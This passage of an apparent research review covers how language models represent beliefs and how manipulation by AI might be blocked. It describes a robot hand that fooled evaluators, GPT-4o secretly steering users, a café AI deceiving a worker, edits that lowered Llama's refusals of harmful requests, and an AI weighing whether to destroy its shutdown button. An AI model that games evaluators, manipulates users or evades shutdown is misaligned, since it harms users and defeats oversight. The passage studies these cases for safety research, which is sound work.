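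Ordering identifiers also become less reliable in longer texts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". When a small Gemma model was given 20 such groups, position determined the answer for groups at either end of the list but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour for those in the middle. For those middle groups, the models relied more on the word in the question and on a direct pointer to the answer. A researcher who edited only the ordering identifiers might therefore control a model's answers about Noor in a story with two characters but not in one with 20.

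### A slot that isn't Noor's

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for what distinguishes a belief from a fact inside language models. They gave models with 7 and 14 billion parameters short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched the activations for small groups of directions that controlled the answer.

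They found two components. The first is a *slot*, which holds the colour. When they replaced its contents with those from another run, the model answered with the colour from that run. The slot doesn't mark "blue" as Anna's opinion. The directions that controlled answers about her belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect across three families of models.

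The second component, which the researchers call a *router*, acts at the end of the question and determines whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. To test it, they took the router's activations from a text about someone's belief that a different object was a different colour, and copied them into a run where the model was about to give the cup's real colour. Every time, the model instead gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour from the other text. When the researchers removed the router for belief from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to zero.

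A text can state a character's belief or leave the reader to infer it from what the character saw. The model stores both kinds of belief in the same slot but fills it in different ways. On Qwen2.5-7B, changing which event the character saw changed an inferred belief 99% of the time, while adding a clause about what she saw never changed a stated one. Inferred beliefs matter more for manipulation, because a café system that keeps Noor away from the almond milk carton changes her belief by changing what she sees, with no narrator to state the result.

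This arrangement makes it hard to change Noor's belief alone. Overwriting the slot changes the answer to whichever question the model is answering, including a question about the milk itself. Changing the router makes the model report a different point of view, but doesn't change the content of any of them. To change only Noor's belief, a researcher would have to overwrite the slot only when the router had selected her belief. The experiments also don't show whether the router can separate Noor's belief from her coworker's, because they mostly compare one person's belief with reality.

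### Photographs and Python

The mechanism may not be specific to beliefs at all. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by Steele and colleagues, extends the slot and router to fictional, hypothetical and past situations. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing three tasks:

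- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck, and the owner then moves it. Where does the picture show it?
- A Python program makes a copy of a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list have each become out of date. In control versions, nothing is out of date, because Alice sees the move, the photographer takes the picture afterwards, or the program gives the original list a second name instead of copying it.

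In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of attention heads in the middle layers signalled whether the belief, picture or list had diverged from the current state, and a later group retrieved the answer. The researchers replaced each head's output and measured how much the answer changed. For divergence, the pattern of effects was very similar across tasks, with a correlation of 0.90 between belief and code and 0.76 between belief and photographs. A direction from one task could also change the answers in another. On belief questions, a direction from the photograph task shifted the balance between the two answers by 23.2 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), slightly more than the 20.9 from the belief task's own direction.

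The divergence signal therefore seems to mean something like "use the old version". It carries part of the information a model needs about Alice, but it isn't a variable for her belief. Holding it fixed could also hold fixed the model's answers about old photographs. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out other, belief-specific components, and they leave open how the signal would work if Alice and Bob had different outdated beliefs.

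### Stored or computed when asked

Steele and colleagues conclude that the model rereads the value from the text when a question requires it, and doesn't keep it in a dedicated store. The lookbacks fit this description. Before the question, Llama has labels that link Carla, the cup and the coffee, and it uses them to find a belief when one is needed. These labels are closer to an index than to a list of beliefs. This makes Llama somewhat like ELK's human simulator, which is also a procedure for producing answers on request.

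The probes provide the best evidence for the opposing view. Zhu and colleagues added a claim to the story that was about the pitcher and didn't mention Noor, yet probes could read from some attention heads whether she would accept it. The model had evidently computed something about her belief without being asked about her. But the prompt presented the claim as a belief, and the researchers read the activations after the claim. The model could have worked out Noor's view when it read the claim instead of storing it during the story.

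Steele and colleagues also trained a probe at the colour word, before any question appears, and it distinguished the believed colour from the real one perfectly. This shows little more than that the information is present, because the words "Anna believes" in the text make the distinction easy to detect. Their interventions suggest that the slot controlling the answer doesn't contain this distinction.

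In a better test, researchers would read the activations at the end of Noor's story, before any claim or question, and then continue the story in ways that depend on what she thinks. If the model had stored her belief, they should be able to find "oat milk" in those activations, change it to "almond milk", and see the change in everything the model later predicts about her.

If the model computes Noor's belief only when needed, the network may contain no stored value for an objective to hold fixed. A researcher could edit the pointers or the visibility identifier each time the model uses them. But changing the visibility identifier amounts to telling the model that Noor saw the swap, which changes her evidence and might lead the model to predict that she complains to her coworker. The researcher could instead ask the model what Noor would believe after each possible action and record the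 answers outside the network. The researcher could then compare these answers across actions, but the model's predictions of what Noor does might not depend on them.

### A changed belief or just a changed answer

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, propose that an edit of this kind counts as changing the model's internal state only if later steps of the computation use the new value as that state requires. Getting the desired answer isn't enough, because an edit can also push the model directly towards that answer.

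They demonstrated the difference with a task that has nothing to do with beliefs. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one state but not what it had written. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the model was using the edited state to work out the next one.

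Ordinary steering did worse by this standard. It made Qwen change verbs from the present to the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish, but only when the edits were 77 and 26 times the size, respectively, of the typical difference between the model's activations with and without the right examples in the prompt. Edits the size of that difference had little effect. A model can therefore give the desired answer without entering the state that would normally produce it.

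The same test would work for Noor. A researcher could set her belief to "almond milk" and then vary the customer. The model should predict that Noor doesn't serve the milk if the customer has a nut allergy, and that she does if the customer asked for almond milk. An edit that only favours one answer would push both predictions toward that answer.

No experiment described here goes that far. Zhu and colleagues changed predicted actions using directions for belief, but they didn't then vary what the character wanted. Sahin and colleagues showed that steering can change which information the model looks up as well as its final answer. When they removed the divergence signal from a false-belief story, the later heads' attention moved from the truck's old location to its current one. Transferring only the change in those heads' queries to an unedited run shifted the answer in the same direction,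 but by less, so looking up a different location explains only part of the effect.

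## Models of what a real evaluator or user believes

Unlike a fictional character's beliefs, a real person's beliefs are not decided by an author, so a model can represent them clearly and still be wrong about them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) argues for modeling a real person's beliefs because human feedback is hard to interpret otherwise. An evaluator rates what they believe an AI system did, so somebody who knows that belief can work out what the rating was about.

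### A hand in front of a ball

Their opening example is a robot hand that people trained to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp and so earned approval.

A small version with invented ratings shows how knowing the evaluator's belief helps:

| Clip | What happens | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
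|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hand holds the ball | The hand holds the ball | 10 |
| 2 | The hand hovers in front of the ball | The hand holds the ball | 10 |
| 3 | The hand misses the ball in plain view | The hand misses the ball | 0 |

Taken at face value, the ratings make hovering as good as grasping. But suppose the developer knows what the evaluator believed about each clip. Let g be the value the evaluator places on the hand holding the ball, and n the value of the hand not holding it. In the first two clips the evaluator believed the hand held the ball, so those ratings give g = 10. The third rating gives n = 0. The hand doesn't hold the ball in clip 2, so that clip is worth 0 to the evaluator, despite the rating of 10. A system trained on the corrected values would gain nothing by hovering.

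The correction requires knowing whether the hand holds the ball in each clip and whether the evaluator thinks it does. In ELK's terms, a direct translator would supply the first fact and a human simulator the second. A human simulator is therefore useful here, even for its mistakes, as long as there is also an honest account of what happened.

### When ratings reveal what people value

Lang and Forré generalise this with a *human belief model*. It contains the features an evaluator cares about, how strongly each feature is present in every possible course of the AI's behaviour, and how strongly the evaluator would believe it to be present. If v lists the values the evaluator places on the features, then

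G = Λv and F = Ev

where G is what each course of behaviour is really worth to the evaluator, and F is the feedback the evaluator gives. Λ and E are tables with one row for each course of behaviour and one column for each feature. Λ records what is there, and E records what the evaluator believes is there. The developer knows both tables and the feedback, and wants to find G.

More than one list of values may fit the feedback. If v and v′ both fit, then Ev = Ev′, so E(v − v′) = 0. The ambiguity is harmless if Λ(v − v′) = 0 too, because both lists then imply the same G. The developer can recover what the evaluator wants if and only if every change to v that leaves the feedback unchanged also leaves G unchanged, which means the kernel of E must lie inside the kernel of Λ. The developer doesn't have to identify v itself, because if two features always occur together, both in reality and in the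 evaluator's mind, for example, it doesn't matter how the value is divided between them.

Suppose the hand sometimes scratches the table behind the ball, where the camera can't see. The evaluator never believes there is a scratch, so the column for scratches in E contains only zeros, and any value for scratches fits the feedback equally well. But Λ records real scratches, so G remains ambiguous however many clips the evaluator rates. To resolve the ambiguity, the developer would have to show the evaluator some scratches or know something in advance about how much people mind them.

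Lang and Forré also consider an evaluator who misses a vulnerability in a piece of code and rates the code highly. A developer who knows about the oversight can avoid treating the rating as approval of the vulnerability, but still doesn't know how bad the evaluator would have thought it was. The developer has to learn that from other code in which the evaluator did notice a vulnerability.

### A model that covers the evaluator's

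In practice, nobody has an exact list of the features an evaluator cares about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement with *belief model covering*. A second model covers the evaluator's own if, for any values the evaluator might have, some choice of values for the second model's features produces the same G and F.

If a covering model has no ambiguity of its own, the developer can use it to recover what the evaluator wants without knowing how the evaluator thinks about it. Let Λ* and E* be the model's tables. Covering guarantees that some list of values w gives E*w = F and Λ*w = G. The developer doesn't know w, but finds some list u with E*u = F. Then E*(u − w) = 0, and because the covering model has no ambiguity, Λ*(u − w) = 0. So Λ*u = G, which is what the evaluator wants.

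A larger model covers more evaluators, but it is also more likely to be ambiguous. Suppose the developer doesn't know that the evaluator thinks in terms of "holding", and instead uses separate features for touching the ball, being too far to one side of it, and being too far in front of it. This covers the evaluator's model, because the last two are both ways of not holding the ball. But the camera doesn't show depth, so the evaluator never believes that the hand is too far in front, and what that feature is worth can't be inferred from the ratings. Clip 2 is therefore ambiguous again, whereas in the smaller model clip 3 resolved the ambiguity because both failures counted as "not holding".

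Writing out a covering model by hand seems hopeless for anything more complicated than a robot hand. Lang and Forré offer a preliminary proposal to get one from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on very broad data. They would use its internal representations as the features and adapt the network so that its representations mimic the evaluator's beliefs. In outline, this would work as follows:

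1. Run the adapted network on each course of behaviour, to get activations that represent what the evaluator believes happened.
2. Fit a linear function that predicts the evaluator's ratings from those activations.
3. Apply the same function to activations that represent what really happened.

The last step works only if both sets of activations represent "the hand holds the ball" in the same way. Steele and colleagues give some reason for hope, because they found that believed and real colours share a slot, which is what someone would want if they planned to learn a value from beliefs and apply it to facts.

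The adapted network also has to model the evaluator's beliefs correctly. Suppose the developer wrongly assumes that the evaluator knew the hovering hand wasn't holding the ball. The rating for clip 2 then seems to be for a hand without the ball, which gives n = 10, while clip 3 still gives n = 0. The least-squares estimate is n = 5. A hand that has learned to hover will produce many hovering clips, and with nine of them for every visible miss, the estimate rises to n = 9, almost the value of a real grasp.

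A human belief model comes close to what a manipulation-blocking objective needs. It gives the evaluator's belief for every possible course of behaviour, including those the AI never takes, so it represents how the belief depends on the AI's actions. However, it covers only what an evaluator believes, when giving a rating, about the AI's behaviour. A café system could have an excellent model of what Noor believes at the end of a shift but no model of what the customer believed while drinking the milk.

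### Reading and writing a user model

Language models also form a picture of whoever is talking to them. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a way to extract this picture and change it. They worked with three models of seven or eight billion parameters and about 58,000 texts. Slightly under half were real conversations with AI assistants, and the rest were prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. For each model, the method works like this:

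1. After a conversation, ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent is harmless, and record how probable it considers each answer.
2. Take the activations h at the end of the conversation and compress them into a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. Give a second copy of the model the same questions without the conversation, and add Bv to its activations.
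4. Adjust A and B until the second copy's answers match the first copy's.

The second copy never sees the conversation, so information about that user can reach it only through v. The researchers call the method *belief self-distillation* because the model supplies its own training labels and nobody has to say what the users were really like.

The compressed list kept most of what a probe could read from the full activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the list scored 0.67 and probes on the full activations 0.70, compared with 0.32 for random numbers. (The score is macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.)

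To change the picture, the researchers took the average list for one kind of user, subtracted it from the average for another, and added the difference to the model's activations through B. They then counted how often the model's answer about the user changed to the new value. For comparison, they tried the same thing with the full activations and with a random direction:

| Model | Compressed list | Full activations | Random direction |
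|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The full activations were slightly better for reading and much worse for writing. Holmov and colleagues trained a direction that worked well for writing, but the edits were not very precise. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, answers about the other 12 also changed 37% of the time on average.

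The model's inferences about the user also affect its answers to questions that aren't about the user. In one example, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low made the travel recommendations cheaper. More seriously, Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% after the researchers shifted the user's inferred intent from adversarial towards benign. Random edits of the same size reduced refusals to 87%, as did changing the user's inferred gender, so about 11 points of the 36-point drop probably come from disturbing the activations rather than from the change in inferred intent.

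The remaining effect may not be specific to intent. The directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and interaction style were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. All four may reflect a general representation in Llama of whether the user is friendly.

### Beliefs about Noor and Noor's beliefs

Holmov and colleagues asked about 13 attributes. Five describe the user's background: gender, continent, education, politics and income. The other eight are the four just mentioned, plus how the user reasons, what kind of evidence they prefer, how they feel, and whether they want the truth or confirmation. None of these is a belief about the world. The method finds the model's estimates of these attributes, but an objective that blocks manipulation needs the user's own beliefs about things like milk.

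The phrases are easy to confuse, and "user beliefs" could mean either. If the café system hides the swap from Noor, she is wrong about the pitcher, but her gender, income, education and intentions stay the same. An objective that held all 13 attributes fixed would not prevent this deception, or any other lie that left them unchanged. It could still block some manipulation that works through the listed attributes, such as making Noor more trusting or playing on her stress.

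Holmov and colleagues say a model's belief about its user has "no external ground truth", since they aim to find out what the model thinks. This makes sense for studying refusals, because a model that mistakes a harmless user for an attacker will refuse because of that mistaken belief. For an objective that protects Noor's belief, the model's view of what she believes is useful only to the extent that it matches what she actually believes.

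Researchers could adapt the method by adding a question such as "What does this user think the pitcher holds?" The adapted method might well find a compact variable that they could read and write. But the label would still come from the model, so if the model misjudged what Noor believed, the method would reproduce the mistake.

A comparison by Holmov and colleagues suggests that probes will do worse on real conversations than on stories. They trained another set of probes on prompts in which users state an attribute outright, such as not having much money. These probes scored 0.99 for Llama on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. Stories about false belief also tend to spell out what a character saw or thought, so a probe trained on them might fail with a real user, who seldom states a belief outright.

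### Simulating 391 people

To find out whether models are right about people's beliefs, researchers have to ask the people. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), most research on language models and persuasion has instead measured whether models write persuasive text, or how they behave in open-ended debates.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with answers one person at a time. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Each participant rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, and rated the statement again. This produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

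Six language models then had to predict the second rating. For each participant, a model received the first rating, the same three comments, how familiar the participant was with the topic, and the participant's demographic details and personality scores. The results were:

| Model | Average difference (human minus model) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
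| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a statistically significant bias in one direction after correction for testing six models. But positive and negative errors cancel in the first column. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest errors, so it predicted the group average almost perfectly and individuals poorly.

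The models also mispredicted how people's opinions would change. Participants often kept their original view, but those who changed it tended to move further than the models predicted. The models predicted frequent small shifts and generally too many neutral opinions. When the models ranked the three comments by how convincing a participant had found them, their rankings had no relation to the participant's own. The average correlation was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones.

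Some models' predictions changed with wording that made little difference to people. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." In Gemini's simulations, support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points among people who saw the positive statement and by only 0.05 among those who saw the negative one. Among the real participants, it fell by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively. If an objective relied on Gemini's model of belief, an agent could change the predicted effect of a conversation by rephrasing the question, with little change in what people came to think.

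Pohl and colleagues then withheld the first rating and asked the models to predict it from everything else they had been given about the participant. All six got the distribution of opinions wrong, and all six were significantly biased when they predicted the second rating from their own guess at the first. In contrast, removing the demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference for the three models the researchers tested this way. So a model can have a good deal of information about a person, including much of what Holmov and colleagues extract, and still fail to predict the person's opinion of penalty shootouts.

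Pohl and colleagues warn of *simulation drift*, in which a model's errors about one round of belief change become its starting point for the next. This would be a problem for any objective that has to follow a belief through a long conversation. A café system could begin the shift with Noor's own account of what she believes, but its estimate could gradually become less accurate unless somebody kept asking her.

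The Reddit comments were public, so the models may have been trained on them and on people's reactions to them, which would have inflated the measured accuracy of their predictions. But within a family, larger models generally made smaller errors, and the best models of late 2026 are more capable than any of the six. They may well do better, although newer models in this study didn't always beat older ones.

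### Manipulation and actual changes of mind

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) studied conversations in which an AI assistant might have a hidden aim. The researchers recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, GPT-4o had secret instructions to steer the user towards something harmful, such as needless spending or emotional dependence on AI. In others, its secret aim was good for the user, and in the rest it had no secret aim. The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o had a personal profile of the user, giving six conditions in all.

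Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the question about investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The ratings let the researchers compare what happened in each conversation with how far the participant's belief moved.

Shen and colleagues first tried four existing systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produce nine scores in total. Eight of the scores had no significant correlation with the size of the change in belief, and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. The researchers don't conclude that the detectors work badly. A conversation can be full of manipulative language and leave the user unmoved, or it can change the user's mind with nothing in the text that looks suspicious. An objective that penalised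 manipulative language would therefore not protect the user's beliefs.

The researchers then asked four models to predict the second rating directly, given the conversation, the statement and the first rating:

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Typical error (RMSE) | Average predicted change (actual: 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 6.1 |
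| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 3.2 |

The correlations show that the models picked up real information about who would change their mind. The errors are less encouraging. Actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so somebody who predicted the average change for every participant would have had a typical error of about 22 by the same measure. GPT-4o improved on this by roughly a tenth, and Llama hardly at all. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, and Llama's were too large on average. (The paper's abstract describes the models as systematically underestimating belief change, but Llama and Gemini overestimated it.)

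Adding personal profiles, with demographic details and personality scores, again made little difference except to DeepSeek, which improved. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the assistant had a personal profile and a harmful aim. All four models did worst when the assistant had a profile and a benign aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies are easier to predict than subtle ones. If so, a belief model used to block manipulation would be least reliable about the kind of influence that is hardest to notice by other means. This is tentative because the average size of the errors didn't differ significantly between conditions for three of the four models. The fourth, Llama, made larger errors when the hidden aim was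 harmful.

### Groups are easier than individuals

Models do much better at predicting averages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants in the United States and had GPT-4 simulate the responses of representative samples of Americans. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85, as good as or better than that of human forecasters.

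This is consistent with the weaker results for individuals. When researchers average over thousands of people, differences in experience, mood and attention mostly cancel, leaving the effect of the text that everybody read. A model can predict this effect well while knowing very little about any one reader. Training on individual responses also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their simulations became meaningfully more accurate, even for studies the model had never seen.

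A good forecast of the average effect could be valuable for a chatbot with millions of users. It might show that a new version would push people towards one political party, even if nobody could say which people. An average is less useful for the café system, which only has to predict Noor. Opposite changes also cancel out in an average, so a system that persuaded half its users of a falsehood and the other half of its opposite might appear to have no effect.

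### A clear variable with the wrong value

The studies of belief change tested models' answers and didn't examine their activations. A network may represent a person's belief more accurately than its answers suggest, just as a quirky model still represents the right answer when it speaks as Bob. To test this, researchers could ask people to rate their own beliefs during a conversation and check whether a probe predicts those ratings better than the model's answers do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a suitable way to collect the ratings, by asking for a numerical belief after every turn instead of only at the beginning and end. It also warns that a simulated person who doesn't update like a human will reveal "only artifacts of the simulator".

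The usual tests of a representation would not expose this problem, because they compare the network with itself. Even if the variable doesn't match what Noor believes, a probe can read it perfectly, an edit can change it cleanly, and the network can use it for every prediction it makes about her.

Suppose Noor tastes the milk while the camera is pointing elsewhere, and realises that it is almond. The café system still represents her as believing it is oat. It then tells her that the pitcher holds oat milk, as the customer ordered, and she decides that she must have imagined the taste. The system has talked her out of a true belief, but an objective that penalised changes to the variable representing her belief would not penalise this, because the variable was "oat" both before and after the conversation.

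## Path-specific objectives and what they hold fixed

Under a path-specific objective, designers calculate an agent's score as if its action had not changed what a person believes or wants. The agent can still cause such changes, but they don't affect its score. Another way to discourage manipulation is to penalise the agent for them. Path-specific objectives rely on diagrams that show which parts of the world an agent could gain by influencing.

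### Reading an incentive off a diagram

In a causal influence diagram, utility nodes make up the agent's score, and the arrows into a decision come from whatever the agent can observe when it chooses. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision, and the person's fitness is the utility. Physical activity also affects fitness, but the system can't observe it. The system can observe the step count on a fitness tracker, so the diagram has an arrow from activity to the step count and another from the step count to the decision.

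To calculate anything, we also need a rule for each node that gives its value in terms of its causes and chance. Every node except the decision starts with a rule. The agent supplies the decision's rule, called its policy, and an optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives such a diagram for a system that picks posts for a user and scores a point for every click. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to make the user more predictable by showing polarising posts.

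Let d* be the optimal decision, and let X(d) be the value that some variable X would take under a different decision d. Write U(d*, X(d)) for the total utility if the agent decides d* while X alone responds as if the decision had been d. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which

E[U(d*, X(d))] ≠ E[U(d*, X(d*))]

where E is the average given what the agent has observed. In other words, it would make a difference to the agent's score if the agent could influence X separately from everything else.

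We can check for this without knowing any of the numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if the arrows lead from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, then either the decision doesn't affect X, so X(d) = X(d*), or X doesn't affect the utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show that whenever the path exists, some choice of rules for the nodes produces an incentive. The test therefore shows where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

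The path has to start at the decision because an agent can't pursue its goal through a variable it can't affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring that about. Likewise, the recommender has no control incentive on the opinions the user held before it chose any posts, but it does have one on later opinions, which lie on the path from posts to clicks.

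Everitt and colleagues remove that incentive by scoring the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts for the user with their original opinions, rather than on real clicks. The user's later opinions then have no arrow to the utility node. This works only if the prediction is about the original user, so they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

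### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues extend this remedy to agents that act over many steps. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning hard to set a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are probably both.

They give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- There may be no ethical ranking of its possible values, or it may be wrong to write one down.
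- There may be a ranking that the designers can't be trusted to describe.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the state is the code that issues the reward, for example, an agent that rewrites the code can also remove the punishment for doing so.
- The law may forbid the reward, as it might if the agent earned money by moving the market price of an asset.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

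Leaving the delicate state out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to change it. For example, a reward based only on clicks still creates an incentive to change users' opinions.

Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press in the right places but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They also compare it to software that makes users type out a command before it deletes their files. That requirement prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop an attacker.

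### The formula

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world at each time step into the delicate state Z and a *robust state* S, which the agent may influence freely. The agent's action affects both states at the next step. Each state also affects the other, and both affect the reward.

The designers choose a default action ā for comparison and assume some policy for the agent's later actions. Let Z(a) be the future course of the delicate state if the agent now takes action a. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of its total reward, or return:

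U(a, Z(a))

An agent with a path-specific objective maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z(ā))

U(a, Z(ā)) is the return from taking action a if the delicate state develops as it would have under the default action ā. Z(ā) is the natural value of that state. Strictly, the effect of an action along the permitted paths is U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)), but the second term is the same for every action, so omitting it doesn't change which action is best.

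The argument that the incentive disappears has three steps:

1. In the diagram, delete every arrow into the delicate state from the current or a later action, and from the robust state at those times. Nothing the agent does now can then reach the delicate state, so by the path test there is no instrumental control incentive on it.
2. Replace whatever those arrows carried with what they would have carried under the default action. The return from action a in this altered model is exactly U(a, Z(ā)).
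3. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real world is therefore optimal for the ordinary return in the altered model, where the incentive doesn't exist.

The formula shows the same thing more directly. The agent chooses a, and a doesn't appear in Z(ā).

### The person can still change

"Holding the delicate state fixed" means fixing it only in the calculation of the agent's score. The agent may still change the person's actual state. A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example.

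A recommender chooses five posts in advance and shows a link to each one after the user clicks the last. The user has a 50% chance of clicking any link to a post about cats. A first link to a post about pandas has only a 40% chance, but a user who clicks it becomes so fond of pandas that they will click every panda link after that. Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 = 0.97 clicks, while five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the delicate state is the user's opinion of pandas, and its natural value is the original opinion, every panda link counts as having a 40% chance. The last row is a variation in which pandas are more popular from the start:

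| Posts | Real average clicks | Average clicks with the original opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas, first link 40% | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| Five about pandas, first link 60% | 3.00 | 1.38 |

An ordinary recommender chooses pandas in either case. With the path-specific objective, it chooses cats over the less popular pandas, because it gets no credit for making the user fonder of them. But it chooses the more popular pandas over cats, since 1.38 is more than 0.97. Users who click the first link then become devoted to pandas, just as they would with the ordinary recommender, but now as a side effect of being shown what they already liked.

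An agent with a path-specific objective tries neither to change the delicate state nor to preserve it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish their method from those that discourage an agent from changing part of its environment, whatever the reason.

The example also shows that somebody has to calculate the score. A real user's opinion depends on the posts they have seen, so their clicks reflect any change in that opinion. If the designers used those clicks as the reward, the incentive to change the user's opinion would return.

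### Three ways to set the natural value

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the natural value:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen to the delicate state if a trusted policy were in control. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a simulation of the whole system.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself. This suits cases where the designers know the usual trend but can't simulate everything.
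- A *fixed state* uses a recorded value, such as the state at the start. This is the simplest method, and it is reasonable if the designers expect little change.

The separate click model in *Agent Incentives* is an example of a fixed state. A fixed state can also mean the current value, updated at each step, rather than the starting value. The two versions differ once side effects build up. If the recommender has already made somebody fond of pandas, only the updated version treats that fondness as natural from then on.

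Whichever method the designers choose, the estimate mustn't depend on anything the action affects. Suppose they estimate a user's "original" opinions from clicks made after the system showed its posts. The posts have already influenced those clicks, so the system can raise its score by influencing the estimate. An inaccurate estimate that the posts can't affect may lead the system to choose the wrong posts, but it gives the system no reason to change anyone's opinions.

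The estimate also shouldn't depend on the agent's current policy, because the usual guarantees that training will converge would then no longer apply. An earlier version of the idea, in Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), illustrates this problem because it takes the natural value from the agent's own choices. Taylor credits the original idea to Chris Olah.

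In one example, an AI ignores its effect on whether somebody presses its shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, each paperclip the AI makes is worth one point. If somebody does, the AI gets ten points for shutting down immediately, five for pressing the button itself and then shutting down, and nothing for making paperclips. It could make ten paperclips, which would cause a human to press the button, or it could destroy the button and make nine.

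Whichever single choice the AI makes, another would have scored more. If it shuts down, the button isn't pressed, so making paperclips would have scored more. If it makes ten paperclips, the button is pressed, so shutting down would have scored more. The only solution is to choose between the two by tossing a coin. The button then has a 50% chance of being pressed, and shutting down and making paperclips are each worth five points. Destroying the button is worth only 4.5, so the AI leaves it alone. But its designers may not have wanted an AI that decides by coin toss whether to shut down.

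### A person in the way

To test the method in a very simple case, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent try to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is blocked by a person standing beside a river. The long way takes so long that the ice cream melts, leaving only a small reward. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three possible actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
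|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the task ends | 1 point, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, 0 points | Nothing happens |

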